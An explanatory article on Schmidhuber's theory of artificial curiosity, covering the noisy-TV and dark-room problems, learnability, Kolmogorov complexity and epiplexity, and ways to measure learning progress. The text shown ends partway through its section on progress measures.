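# How to Judge Whether an Agent Is Curious: Learnable Patterns, Trivial Patterns and Noise

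## Why trivial patterns and noise both count against a curious agent

In everyday speech, curiosity is the wish to find things out. Researchers who build learning machines use the word more narrowly, for a programmable tendency to seek experiences because the machine learns from them, whether or not they help with any task. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, defined it as "the desire to improve a predictor of the reactions of an environment". He argued that such a system should spend little time on what it can already predict or will never predict. Under the resulting standard, Schmidhuber's criterion, a curious agent prefers regularities it can learn but has not yet learned over both trivial patterns and noise.

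A trivial pattern is a regularity the agent already predicts or masters at once, so more exposure teaches it nothing. Noise is a run of observations with no regularity that anyone could learn. The usual example is fair coin flips, since past flips don't help predict the next one. Most people will agree that a curious agent should not keep watching something it already knows. It is less obvious that watching noise also counts against the agent, because noise is always new, and Schmidhuber himself got this wrong in his first design.

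An agent is anything that observes and acts, such as a robot, a game-playing program or an infant. Its world model predicts what the agent will observe next from its current observations and actions. The prediction error is the difference between that prediction and what the agent then observes, and the world model learns by adjusting itself to reduce its error in similar situations. A separate part, the controller, picks the agent's actions.

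Engineers often train the controller by reinforcement learning. The controller tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and comes to favour the actions that bring more of it. Nobody tells it which action was right. *Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback* (Schmidhuber, 1990) describes a version in which a teacher only occasionally signals whether the system is in a desirable state, and the system has to discover for itself how to get there. The reward usually comes from a task, such as scoring points in a game. In addition to this reward, or in place of it, a curious agent has an intrinsic reward, which it computes from its own learning or surprise.

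### Three channels

Suppose an agent can watch one of three channels at a time. The first shows a light that is always on. The second shows a light that flashes in a repeating sequence of twenty steps, which the agent has not yet worked out. The third shows the result of a new fair coin flip every second.

A curious agent should end up watching the flashing light, but the channels carry no labels, so it has to sample them first. A few seconds are enough to judge the steady light. The coin takes longer, because its first dozen flips look much like the first dozen steps of an unfamiliar sequence. An agent should therefore be faulted for watching noise only if it stays after long watching has brought no better predictions. *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts* (Schmidhuber, 2006) includes this in its description of curious babies and scientists,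 who drop the things they expect to remain unpredictable "despite some effort".

The agent should keep watching the flashing light as long as its predictions keep improving. Once it can predict every flash, it should leave, because the sequence is then trivial too. If the world has only these three channels, the agent has nothing left to learn at that point.

### The first proposal: pay for errors

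A practical problem led Schmidhuber to curiosity. A world model learns from experience, and the controller decides which experience it gets. Many systems around 1990 collected this experience by acting at random. Schmidhuber warned that year that if the controller and model learn side by side instead, the controller may settle into performing "the same silly actions all the time". The model then never learns what other actions would do, and the controller, which relies on the model, keeps repeating the same ones. Something therefore has to make the controller explore what the model does not know.

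Schmidhuber's first answer was to reward the controller whenever the model's predictions fail, so that it learns to seek out situations where they do. The model also learns in those situations, so its predictions improve, the reward shrinks, and the controller moves on to parts of the world that the model still gets wrong. Boredom is thus a by-product of learning and needs no separate rule. *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (Schmidhuber, 2019) describes the arrangement as a contest between two neural networks, in which one minimises the quantity that the other maximises.

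This agent behaves well on the first two channels. The steady light stops producing reward almost at once, and the flashing light stops once the model has learned the sequence. The coin never stops producing reward, because the model predicts about half of the flips wrong however long it trains, and each wrong prediction rewards the controller. The agent therefore ends up at the coin and stays there.

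The controller in such an agent has found the best source of reward in its world and is exploiting it competently. The flaw is in the reward, which assumes that the model will improve wherever its error is high. Schmidhuber later called this assumption optimistic. It does little harm in many deterministic worlds, where the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and Schmidhuber still considers the 1990 reward a fine exploration strategy for them. When outcomes depend on chance, however, the error can stay high without the model improving. His usual example is an agent stuck in front of a television that shows white noise, and researchers now call any such source of endless unpredictable images a noisy TV.

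A deterministic process has the same effect as noise if it is too complicated for the model to predict. The prediction errors persist and the controller keeps collecting reward for them, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

### The 1991 correction: pay for improvement

In the 1991 paper, Schmidhuber says a model-building system can waste training time by exploring parts of the world that it already models well, or parts that it has little prospect of modelling better. Random exploration wastes time in both ways, and the 1990 reward prevents only the first.

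His remedy keeps the controller and the model but changes what the controller is rewarded for. The system should learn which actions lead to *future improvement* of the world model, and favour them. He also meant this change to help the system learn the parts of an environment with easy rules before those with hard ones. To do so, it needs an internal estimate of how much it can expect to learn from each part.

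A single prediction error is not enough to make that estimate. An error on the coin may be as large as an error on the flashing light, but the errors develop differently over time. Schmidhuber therefore adds a confidence module, a second predictor that receives the same input as the world model and learns to predict how wrong the world model will be. He suggests that the module could estimate the probability that the prediction fails, by counting how often predictions have failed on this input before, or it could estimate the expected size of the error. Either estimate could cover the whole prediction or each component separately. In his experiments, the module predicted the absolute difference between the model's output and the correct value.

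At each step the system predicts, acts, observes the outcome, and adjusts both the world model and the confidence module. It then compares what the confidence module expected before the adjustment with what it expects for the same input afterwards:

$$\Delta o_C(t) = o_C(t) - \bar{o}_C(t)$$

Here $o_C(t)$ is the expected error before learning and $\bar{o}_C(t)$ the expected error after it. The difference is the intrinsic reward. It is positive when the system has come to expect less error in this kind of situation and negative when it has come to expect more. The controller's aim from time $t_0$ on is to maximise the expected sum of these changes,

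$$E\left\{\sum_{t \ge t_0} \gamma^{\,t-t_0}\,\Delta o_C(t+1)\right\}$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, keeps the sum finite by giving later rewards less weight. Because the aim is a sum over the future, the controller can have reason to cross a stretch of dull territory to reach something learnable on the far side.

The formula explains why the coin stops attracting the agent. If we ignore the discount and assume the system keeps a separate estimate for each situation, the rewards from one situation add up to the expected error at the start minus the expected error at the end, because the terms in between cancel. The total reward from a situation is therefore limited to the fall in expected error that learning can bring about there. That fall is large for the flashing light. With the coin, a run of lucky guesses lowers the expected error a little, a run of unlucky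 ones raises it again, and over time the gains and losses cancel out. Under the 1990 reward, by contrast, the total from the coin grows for as long as the agent watches.

However, the controller is rewarded for a change in the system's estimate of its error, and that estimate can change even when the model doesn't. If the confidence module starts by overestimating the model's error on the coin, the controller is rewarded while the estimate falls to the true rate of one half. It is penalized if the estimate starts too low and has to rise. The effect ends once the module has learned the true error rate, but the agent's early behaviour can be misleading.

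Schmidhuber also sketches a version that replaces the confidence module with a network that learns to predict how learning will change the model's output. The reward is the size of the predicted change. On noise, the model's output moves up after one observation and down after the next, so the network learns to predict the average change, which is close to zero. This works because the system averages the changes before taking the absolute value. If it took the absolute value of each change first, every change caused by noise would count as learning.

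### The experiment with 100 states

Schmidhuber tested the idea on an agent that moved around a two-dimensional world of 100 states. The environment reacted to the agent partly at random and partly by fixed rules, and the world model had to predict the reactions. The world model, confidence module and controller were ordinary neural networks, as was a fourth module that scored pairs of situations and actions. The controller learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward will follow from each action in each situation. The agent still took some actions at random.

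Schmidhuber compared the curious agent with one that explored purely at random. He measured error as the sum of squared differences between the model's predictions and the correct values for the *deterministic* reactions. This error fell up to ten times faster with curiosity than with random search. He explains that the curious agent soon found the states where its model could still improve and concentrated on them, while the random agent kept returning to states where it had nothing to learn.

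The result fits the argument but is weak evidence for it. "Up to" describes the best case, and the paper does not give the number of runs, the spread between them or the share of states that were random. It refers readers to a technical report, FKI-149-91, for the details. A more important limitation is that the experiment did not include an agent of the 1990 kind, which is rewarded for errors. The experiment therefore shows that directed exploration can beat blind exploration, but not that rewarding improvement beats rewarding error. By Schmidhuber's reasoning, the older agent should have done badly in a partly random world, perhaps worse than chance.

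*curiosity-three-regions*, a small open-source reconstruction of the experiment, states that its makers could not retrieve that report in full and had to design the world themselves. Their world has a trivial region with four fixed values to memorise, a region of pure noise and a learnable region with 128 values. Over 5,000 steps of one run, the agent spent 43 per cent of its time in the learnable region, 33 per cent in the noise and 24 per cent in the trivial region. All ten runs produced the same order.

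The reconstruction's agent spends a third of its time on noise, which is a lot. According to the documentation, this happens because of one simplification, which is that the reward counts falls in error but sets rises to zero. Chance rises therefore no longer cancel chance falls, as they did for the 1991 agent watching the coin, and noise keeps producing a small reward. The roboticist Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues had raised a related worry about the 1991 method itself, that comparing the learner just before and just after a single experience is sensitive to random fluctuation. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, replies that on random input the small changes cancel each other. He is right about the long-run average, as long as the system keeps the negative changes, but the fluctuations are still present over a short stretch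 of behaviour.

### The dark room and the white-noise screen

Schmidhuber's 2010 article contains the two examples that people now most often associate with the criterion. In the first, an agent with a camera sits in a dark room. Its observations never change, and it soon predicts them perfectly. In the second, the same agent sits in front of a screen of white noise, where every image is new and it can predict none of them. By the measure of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, the agent receives almost no information in the dark room and an enormous amount from the screen. Schmidhuber considers the agent bored in both cases because it has nothing further to learn, and he rejects the older notion of surprise for that reason.

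An agent that seeks high prediction error gets stuck at the screen of noise, and one that seeks low prediction error gets stuck in the dark room. Schmidhuber raises the dark-room objection to the theory of the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues, in which an agent acts to make its predictions come true. They had anticipated the objection, and he quotes them on it. An agent rewarded for reducing its prediction error leaves either place as soon as the error stops falling.

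The agent can measure progress only where it has already been, but it can learn to predict where else it will make progress. Schmidhuber illustrates this with coloured boxes. Every red box contains a new geometric pattern that the agent can easily learn, and every blue box contains white noise. After opening a few of each, the controller can learn to open the next unopened red box. The agent doesn't know what is in that box, but the colour indicates that there will be something to learn.

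What counts as boring depends on the observer. On his web page *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, Schmidhuber compares a piece of music that someone has just heard fifty times in a row with one whose rhythm and tonality are completely unfamiliar. The first has become too predictable, and the second seems arbitrary. A listener who grew up with the second style might find that piece more rewarding. In Schmidhuber's account, interest lies in a particular listener's progress and not in the work. The account therefore doesn't need a fixed ideal ratio of expected to unexpected elements, which several twentieth-century writers on aesthetics had looked for in art.

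### What the argument takes for granted

The agent predicts the steady light perfectly and the coin not at all, yet watching either one counts against it for the same reason. If curiosity aims at a better world model, then an hour of watching is worth only as much as it improves the model. Watching the light brings no improvement because the agent already predicts it perfectly, and watching the coin brings none because its flips can't be predicted any better. The two kinds of waste in the 1991 paper are also essentially one kind, since the agent can expect little further improvement in a part of the world it already models well.

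So the argument depends on its premise, which Schmidhuber states openly. The 2006 paper assumes "a priori that world model building is good and should be done", and sets aside the possibility that curiosity may harm the agent. In 2010 Schmidhuber adds that one can always design an environment in which a preference for new regularities makes an agent do worse at its task. The criterion therefore measures how well an agent pursues one aim, and leaves open whether a different aim would be wiser. It also does not cover other kinds of curiosity, such as wanting to know how one particular coin landed.

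Watching the coin is a waste only if the agent could be learning something elsewhere. If nothing is left to learn, it doesn't matter which channel the agent watches. In a world that can change, the light that is always on might one day go out. An occasional look at a familiar thing then has some chance of improving the model, so an agent that never checks what it knows is making a mistake too. The random actions in the 1991 design provide such checks, though only by accident.

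### Berlyne and the middle level

Psychologists had reached a similar conclusion decades earlier from a different premise. Wu (2015), in *Computational Curiosity*, traces the idea to Wilhelm Wundt, who in 1874 related the strength of a stimulus to how pleasant it feels and proposed that there is an optimal level. In 1960 the psychologist Daniel Berlyne applied this idea to exploration. In his account, novelty, uncertainty, conflict and complexity all raise an organism's arousal (roughly, its alertness and activation). The organism is bored or does nothing when stimulation is too low, withdraws when it is too high, and explores when it is in between.

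The evidence for a preference for intermediate complexity is mixed. *Examining Complexity across Domains* reviews studies of pictures and music. Some found that people liked intermediate complexity best, but a considerable number found that liking simply rose or fell with complexity, or found no clear relation. *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques* cites recent support for the preference, which it calls the "Goldilocks principle".

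Berlyne's account and Schmidhuber's agree about the steady light and the fair coin, but Berlyne's concerns the level of stimulation and Schmidhuber's the rate of learning. In some settings the two are linked. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* presents a mathematical model in which the amount an observer learns first rises and then falls as the observation becomes more surprising, so the observer learns most from moderate surprise. The two accounts disagree about a coin that lands heads four times in five. An agent can learn the bias in about a hundred flips. After that it should always guess heads, and it will still be wrong one time in five. The coin remains less predictable than the steady light and more predictable than the fair coin, so an agent that looks for a middling level of uncertainty has good reason to keep watching. By Schmidhuber's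 criterion, the agent should leave once it knows the bias, because it has nothing more to learn.

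## Deciding what is learnable for a particular learner

To apply Schmidhuber's criterion, a tester has to decide whether a stream of data contained a regularity that the agent could have learned. The answer depends on the agent as well as on the stream. A tester can easily say that an agent has nothing more to learn from a coin, because everyone knows how coins work, but the agent sees only the results. When the stream is unfamiliar, the tester also has only the data to go on in judging whether the agent should have stayed with it.

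"Learnable" always means predictable by a given learner after a given amount of data and computation. A learner that remembers only the last step can't reliably predict the light that flashes in a repeating sequence of twenty steps, because a flash may come just before darkness at one point in the sequence and just before another flash at another. A learner with a longer memory still can't tell that the sequence repeats until it has watched for more than twenty steps. Even with enough memory and data, a learner may lack the computing time to find the rule, which hardly matters for this light but is a serious limit for other sequences.

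### Three sequences that look alike

Suppose three channels each show a million zeros and ones. The first shows fair coin flips, which are white noise in binary form. The second shows the output of a pseudorandom generator, a short program that turns a small starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The third shows the binary digits of pi.

A weak learner might count how often a one follows a zero, or how often each block of ten digits occurs. It will find nothing useful in any of the three channels and will keep guessing half the digits wrong. Stronger statistics don't help much either. According to Wikenigma's *Pi (π) normality*, the many trillions of digits of pi computed so far appear to pass all tests for randomness. The same page quotes the mathematician Colva Roney-Dougal, who suggests treating a sequence that keeps passing such tests as "innocent until proved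 guilty". By that standard, the digits of pi would pass as random until someone compared them with pi.

The channels differ in the length of the program needed to produce them. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints the sequence and then stops. Switching to another programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount. A program can always store the whole sequence and print it, so the complexity is never much greater than the length of the sequence.

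A run of coin flips can almost never be produced by a program shorter than the run itself, because there are too few short programs to cover all the possible results. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) state in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the probability that a program can save $c$ bits or more on a run of fair flips is below $2^{-c}$, so fewer than one run in a million can be shortened by even twenty bits. By contrast, a program for a million digits of pi needs only a formula and an instruction about when to stop, and a program for the generator's output needs only the generator and the seed.

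A learner that found the program for pi could predict every later digit. To predict the generator's output, it would also have to find the seed, and cryptographers design secure generators to make that infeasible. No polynomial-time algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the seed's length) can predict the next bit of such a generator noticeably better than by guessing. Cryptographers conjecture that such generators exist, and modern encryption relies on that conjecture.

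Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. The time-bounded version, which is the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence within $r$ steps, still classes the generator's output as highly regular because, as Finzi and colleagues point out, the generator is a short program that runs quickly. The time limit applies to running the program, but the learner's difficulty is in finding it. Someone who has to guess a 256-bit seed faces $2^{256}$ possibilities, however fast each one is to check.

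### Why nobody can certify noise

No procedure can correctly sort all sequences into those with patterns and those that are patternless noise. Suppose a procedure could correctly certify that particular sequences have a complexity above a million bits, meaning that no program of a million bits or less can print them. Someone could then write a program that applies the procedure to every sequence in turn and prints the first one it certifies. If the procedure is of ordinary size, the whole program would be far shorter than a million bits, yet it would print a sequence that no program that short can print. So the procedure either makes mistakes or never certifies any sequence of that complexity.

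The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that mathematical proof has a corresponding limit. Every formal system has a number $L$ such that no proof in the system can show that a particular sequence has a complexity above $L$, even though nearly all sequences do. Finzi and colleagues note that $L$ is often no more than a few thousand bits.

Finding a program shorter than the sequence it produces shows that the sequence is not noise, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is. In *Information-Theoretic Computational Complexity*, Chaitin recalls a course at Columbia University in the early 1960s in which students competed to write the shortest program for each exercise. They realised that only a proof could show that a program was the shortest, however long they had tried and failed to beat it.

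A time limit removes the obstacle in principle, because the tester could run every program shorter than the sequence for $r$ steps and check whether any of them prints it. But for a sequence of a hundred bits, this means trying about $2^{100}$ programs.

An agent that has watched a channel for a long time without improving is in the same position as those students. It may be watching noise or be about to find the rule, and its record of errors can be the same in both cases.

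### A learner that got stuck on a learnable sequence

Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, provide a good example of both possibilities. They trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, to predict permuted congruential generators. These are widely used but not designed to be secure. The default generator in NumPy, a standard library for numerical work in Python, is one of them. At each step the generator updates a hidden number $s$:

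$$s_i = (a\,s_{i-1} + c) \bmod m$$

The generator multiplies the previous number by $a$, adds $c$, and keeps the remainder after dividing by $m$, the modulus. It then shifts, rotates and combines the bits of the result, and outputs only some of them. Predicting the next number is much easier without this scrambling, and *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) reports success in that case with moduli up to $2^{32}$.

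In one experiment, Tao and Barkeshli left out the scrambling, used a modulus of $2^{16}$, and revealed only one bit of the hidden number at each step. To a person, the output would look like coin flips. After training on many such sequences, the model predicted the 256th bit of a new one with 95 per cent accuracy, even though that sequence's values of $a$ and $c$ had not appeared in its training data.

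With the scrambling and a modulus of $2^{20}$, success depended on what the model had learned before. A model that started from random weights got stuck. After 75,000 training steps of 512 sequences each, it predicted the 640th number correctly only 4 per cent of the time. With 1,024 possible values, that is above chance but of little use. A model that had first learned the generator with a modulus of $2^{18}$ skipped the long period of little improvement and learned the $2^{20}$ version within the same number of steps.

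Tao and Barkeshli looked for the reason inside a smaller network. Its deeper layers started to change quickly only after its internal representations of the individual numbers had become usable. When the network had been pretrained on a smaller modulus, it kept its representations of the numbers it had already met, and the full set became usable almost immediately. So some of the apparent stagnation was probably preparation that had not yet reduced the prediction error.

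This is a problem for an agent whose reward is a fall in error, because it would have received almost no reward during the flat stretch and would have left. Leaving would have been sensible for the model with random weights, which was limited to 75,000 steps, but a mistake for a model with the right earlier training, even though the sequence was the same.

Larger generators also take more outputs to learn. The number of outputs the model had to see before its accuracy passed 90 per cent grew as $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{m}$. NumPy's default generator has a hidden number of 128 bits, so if the trend continued that far, a model would need about nine billion billion outputs. Tao and Barkeshli also describe an attack by Bouillaguet and colleagues that recovers this generator's hidden number from only 64 outputs, using up to 20,000 hours of processor time. The attackers know the multiplier, the modulus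 and the scrambling in advance, and without that knowledge the sequence is not learnable in practice.

### Short descriptions that take long to run

Even a learner that has the right program may not be able to use it. Some objects have a short description that takes a long time to unfold, and the physicist Charles Bennett introduced *logical depth* to describe them. In *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012), he defines it as the amount of computation needed to produce an object from a description of nearly minimal length. It is meant to capture the kind of complexity that living things have. In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett describes complex states as ones that would be implausible without a long causal history.

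The steady light is shallow by this definition, and so is noise, because the shortest program for noise just prints it. Pi is fairly shallow too, since an ordinary computer can produce a million digits in moments. A list of the best move in every possible chess position is probably deep, because a short program could compute it from the rules by trying every continuation, but no computer could finish running it.

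Logical depth measures how long a description takes to run, but a description that runs quickly can still be hard to find, as with the seed of a secure generator. The two problems overlap, because a learner that finds programs by trying them out has to wait for the right one to finish. A tester can often separate them by giving the learner the rule. A learner given the formula for pi can predict its digits from then on, but one given the rules of chess still can't compute the list and has to learn approximations, such as how much each piece is worth.

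### Information for an observer with limited computation

Finzi and colleagues build the observer's limits into the definition of information. Let $X$ be a source of data and $T$ a limit on running time. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within that limit, they pick the one that gives the shortest description overall:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T}\left\{\,|P| + E\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

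Here $|P|$ is the length of the program, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to specify the data using the program's probabilities. The length of the winning program is the *epiplexity* of the source, which measures the structure this observer can extract. The second term is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what the observer still finds unpredictable.

Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy are both small for the steady light. For coin flips, epiplexity is small and time-bounded entropy is large. Finzi and colleagues prove that a secure generator has almost the same values as coin flips for any observer limited to polynomial time. Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity led to the opposite conclusion because it measured one particular output, and a program for that output could include the seed. Here $X$ is a source with an unknown seed, so no program can do well by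 storing the seed.

They also trained language-model networks on three cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells that are either on or off, and a fixed rule updates each cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The networks were given a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 updates later. They learned Rule 15 almost at once, made no progress on Rule 30, and improved slowly on Rule 54 throughout training. Rule 15 thus behaved like the steady light, Rule 30 like the coin and Rule 54 like the flashing light, although each rule is a table of just eight entries.

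Rule 30 has no randomness. In another of their experiments, a transformer learned to predict it only eight updates ahead, and did so as well as possible. Rule 30 was noise only for these networks, at the longer distance and with the computation they had.

Experiments with Rule 54 show that more computation can also change what a learner finds. Networks with modest computation learned a growing collection of moving patterns and what happens when they collide. Beyond a certain amount of computation, a network that worked through the intermediate updates did better, and the best description suddenly became much shorter. Finzi and colleagues think this network had probably learned the rule itself.

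Most real data mix structure and noise. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on a large set of small images and found that more than 99 per cent of the information was random to those networks, mainly because nobody can predict exact pixel values. An agent can therefore learn something worthwhile from a channel even if most of its prediction error never goes away.

### Forecasting the next breakthrough

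These measures describe what a learner has extracted or could extract, but an agent has to choose what to study before it knows either. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) makes this objection to the usual measures of curiosity. Information gain is how far an observation shifts a learner's probabilities over hypotheses, and compression progress is how many bits the learner saves in describing its past observations. Like learning progress, both are available only after the learner has studied the data. That is too late to help an agent decide which of a thousand unexamined data sets to study, and training on all of them would use the effort that choosing was meant to save.

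The 1991 controller deals with this by learning to predict its own reward. Herrmann and Schmidhuber give three reasons why such predictions are hard to learn. The target keeps changing, because things stop being interesting once the agent has learned them. Each example of progress may require a full training run. When an agent learns from many pieces of data together, it is hard to tell which produced the improvement. They therefore ask how much an agent can predict from the shape of its progress so far, without knowing the content.

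They start with an idealised learning curve, the complexity-against-runtime profile. They join the new object to the agent's compressed record of its past to form $x$, because the new object may help the agent describe what it already had. They then plot the time-bounded complexity of $x$ against the running time allowed. At very short running times, the only usable program is the one that copies $x$ out in full. As the limit rises, slower but shorter programs become usable and the curve drops. Each drop is a breakthrough, and the curve of a logically deep object still drops at enormous running times.

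Suppose the agent has seen this curve up to some cutoff. To calculate the chance of another drop, Herrmann and Schmidhuber measure effort as the number of bits allowed for a model of the regularities in $x$. If the cutoff is at $t$ bits and the last drop came at $\hat m$ bits, they call the gap $t - \hat m$ the stagnation length. The probability of a further drop is

$$p = 2^{-(t-\hat m) + O(\log \hat n)}$$

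where $\hat n$ is the length of $x$. Apart from the correction term $O(\log \hat n)$, every additional bit of stagnation halves the chance.

The proof counts sequences. Let $\hat k$ be the length of the best description found so far. If there is no further structure to find, the $\hat k - \hat m$ bits outside the model are arbitrary, which allows about $2^{\hat k - \hat m}$ different sequences. A sequence with a later drop needs a model of at least $t$ bits, which leaves at most $\hat k - t$ arbitrary bits and allows only about $2^{\hat k - t}$ sequences. Dividing the second number by the first gives the formula. Sequences with a later drop therefore exist, but they are far rarer than sequences without one.

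The correction term is not negligible. For a sequence of a million bits, $\log_2 \hat n$ is about 20, and the formula allows an unspecified multiple of that. The formula may therefore give little information until the stagnation is many tens of bits long.

In this analysis, the time since the last breakthrough matters far more than the number or size of earlier ones. Many practical systems instead rank tasks by the size of the latest improvement.

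### How the forecast depends on the assumed world

The calculation also needs a prior, an assumption about which sequences the world tends to produce. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three. The length prior treats $x$ as if it had been typed at random, so all sequences of the same length are equally likely. The algorithmic prior treats $x$ as the output of a randomly typed program, so sequences with short programs are more likely. The speed prior also gives less weight to programs that run for a long time.

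The length and algorithmic priors both give the exponential decline, but the expected saving is much larger under the algorithmic prior. If another drop comes, the expected saving is about two bits under the length prior and half the distance between $\hat k$ and $t$ under the algorithmic prior. When that distance is 100 bits and the stagnation is long, another drop is about 99 times as likely under the algorithmic prior, and the overall expected saving is about 2,475 times as large. Under the speed prior, the chance of another drop is practically zero.

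An agent's decision to stay or leave can therefore depend on what kind of world it assumes, and it can't determine the kind of world from its learning curve. In *Position*, a January version of the work, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) describe the link between past and future progress as "highly sensitive to the underlying distribution of objects".

The theorems also convert bits of effort into running time through the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest time that any program of a given length can run before it stops. This function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so the result does not mean that an agent's chances halve with every hour or every thousand training steps. The near-zero forecast under the speed prior results partly from these extreme running times.

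To see whether the pattern holds at realistic running times, Herrmann and Schmidhuber ran every program up to a certain length in three simple systems, for at most 100,000 steps per program. They ran about 120 million programs in 2-tag systems, which repeatedly remove two symbols from the front of a string and add others at the end; about 34 million in Rule 110, a cellular automaton that can carry out any computation; and about 2.3 billion in Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language. They could then plot program length against actual running time for outputs that several programs produced.

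In all three systems, the average remaining saving shrank towards zero as the time since the last saving grew. It was largest under the algorithmic prior. Under the speed prior, it was larger than in the theory, especially for Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly.

So recency is informative at ordinary running times too, at least for very small programs. But these experiments didn't test a learner, because the researchers found the shortest programs by trying them all. The theory likewise describes the best possible curve, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider it reasonable to assume that a well-calibrated learner stays close to it. Tao and Barkeshli's stuck transformer was far from that curve, since a short, fast program for its data existed. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also expect exceptions to the pattern, such as weather and living organisms, which have structure at many scales.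 For these, a long history of discoveries should be a better sign of more to come.

### When giving up is justified

An agent's experience so far can be reason enough to leave a channel, even without proof that the channel is noise. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, adds that a curious agent will get bored by something when learning to compress it would take more effort than learning to compress other things. He defines optimal curiosity relative to the limits of the agent's compressor. One of his measures accounts for running time by treating a program that is one bit shorter as worth a doubling of the running time.

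An agent is justified in giving up when it can reasonably expect to make more progress elsewhere for the same effort. An agent that leaves a secure generator after a fair trial has done as well as one that leaves a coin, even though a short program produces the generator's output. The decision should be provisional, because if the agent later masters a smaller generator, it has good reason to try the larger one again.

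### What a tester can do

A tester who builds the channels knows how they work, so they don't need proof that a channel is noise. The noise can come from a physical random source or from a secure generator whose seed the agent cannot reach. An ordinary software generator with a small hidden state is a poor choice because a transformer may learn it. Having built in the noise, the tester also knows the noise floor, which is the error that remains however long the agent trains.

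A pattern that a short program can generate may still be too hard for a particular agent to learn, so the tester should train several reference learners on each learnable channel: a simple frequency counter, a small network, a network with the agent's own size and earlier training, and a learner that is given the rule. If the frequency counter succeeds quickly, the channel is probably trivial for the agent. If only the learner given the rule succeeds, the agent should not be marked down for leaving. If the network that matches the agent learns the channel within the agent's budget, and the agent left early without finding anything better, the tester has evidence that the agent is not curious.

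The result means little without the budget, which includes the amount of data, the number of training steps, the memory, the computing time and whatever the learner had learned beforehand. In Tao and Barkeshli's failed run, a four-layer transformer that started from random weights did not learn this generator in 75,000 steps. Their pretrained model did learn it, so it would have been wrong to call the generator "unlearnable". A tester should describe such a failure as "not learned by this learner within this budget".

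## Choosing a measure of learning progress

After building suitable channels, a tester still needs to measure how much a learner gains from watching each one. A curious agent needs the same measure as its intrinsic reward. Learning progress is the fall in a learner's prediction error over a stretch of experience, but this definition doesn't specify which observations to calculate the error on or which versions of the learner to compare. A bad choice can make random coin flips seem to offer as much progress as a learnable pattern.

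In the formulas below, $\theta_t$ is the world model just before it trains on observation $t$, $\theta_{t+1}$ is the model just after, and $e_t(\theta)$ is the error that model $\theta$ makes on that observation. The worked examples use a very small learner that predicts the next value of a channel that shows 0 or 1. Its prediction is a single number between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.5 and moves a tenth of the way towards each observed value. Its error is the squared difference between the prediction and the observed value.

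### Raw prediction error

$$r_t = e_t(\theta_t)$$

The 1990 reward is the learner's prediction error. It takes little extra computation, because the learner already calculates its error in order to train, and it needs no second network or stored history. On the steady light, the small learner's reward falls from 0.25 to 0.2025, then to 0.164, and so on towards zero. On the coin, it always averages at least 0.25 a flip, because the best possible prediction is 0.5.

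Some later systems keep the formula but change what counts as an error. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) describes one that compares prediction and outcome only in features the agent can control. This helps with background noise, but it may not help when the agent holds the television's remote control, because the agent's actions then cause the noise.

### Improvement on the observation just seen

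$$r_t = e_t(\theta_t) - e_t(\theta_{t+1})$$

An agent can predict an observation, train on it, predict it again, and take the reduction in error as its reward. This method needs only one extra prediction and seems to measure improvement directly.

Suppose the small learner predicts 0.5 for the coin, sees a 1, and moves to 0.55. Its squared error on that flip falls from 0.25 to 0.2025, an apparent gain of 0.0475. But the next flip is still as likely to be 0 as 1, so the expected error on it is

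$$\tfrac12(0.45)^2 + \tfrac12(0.55)^2 = 0.2525$$

which is slightly worse than before. The learner has learned nothing. If the channel is the steady light, the next value is certain to be 1, and the same step lowers the expected error to 0.2025. The gain of 0.0475 is then real. The reward is identical in the two cases.

The problem remains however long the agent watches. After each step, this learner still has 81 per cent of its error on the observation it has just seen, so its reward is always 19 per cent of the raw prediction error and shares its weakness. The total reward from the light never exceeds 0.25, whereas the coin yields about 0.05 a flip and on average passes that total by the sixth flip.

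A learner that takes smaller steps as it gains experience does better. If its prediction is the running average of $n$ flips, the reward falls to about $0.5/n$ per flip. The total reward still grows without limit, but only logarithmically in $n$.

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) uses this formula to represent Schmidhuber's 1991 reward. In the paper's test, an agent rewarded by the formula learned a worse world model than one that moved randomly. The formula simplifies Schmidhuber's proposal, in which the agent compared expected errors rather than errors on a single observation.

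### Improvement on fresh observations

$$r_t = E_x\left[e(x;\theta_t) - e(x;\theta_{t+1})\right]$$

The remedy is to score both versions of the model on observations $x$ from the same source that neither has trained on. For the step from 0.5 to 0.55, this correctly gives a gain of 0.0475 for the light and a loss of 0.0025 for the coin. Over a long stretch of coin flips, the gains and losses cancel.

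The measure is right on average but needs a lot of data. On any single fresh flip, the step looks like a gain of 0.0475 or a loss of 0.0525. It would take about 400 fresh flips to reduce the typical error of the estimate to 0.0025, the size of the true effect. An agent that has to collect those flips itself may spend more time measuring its progress than learning.

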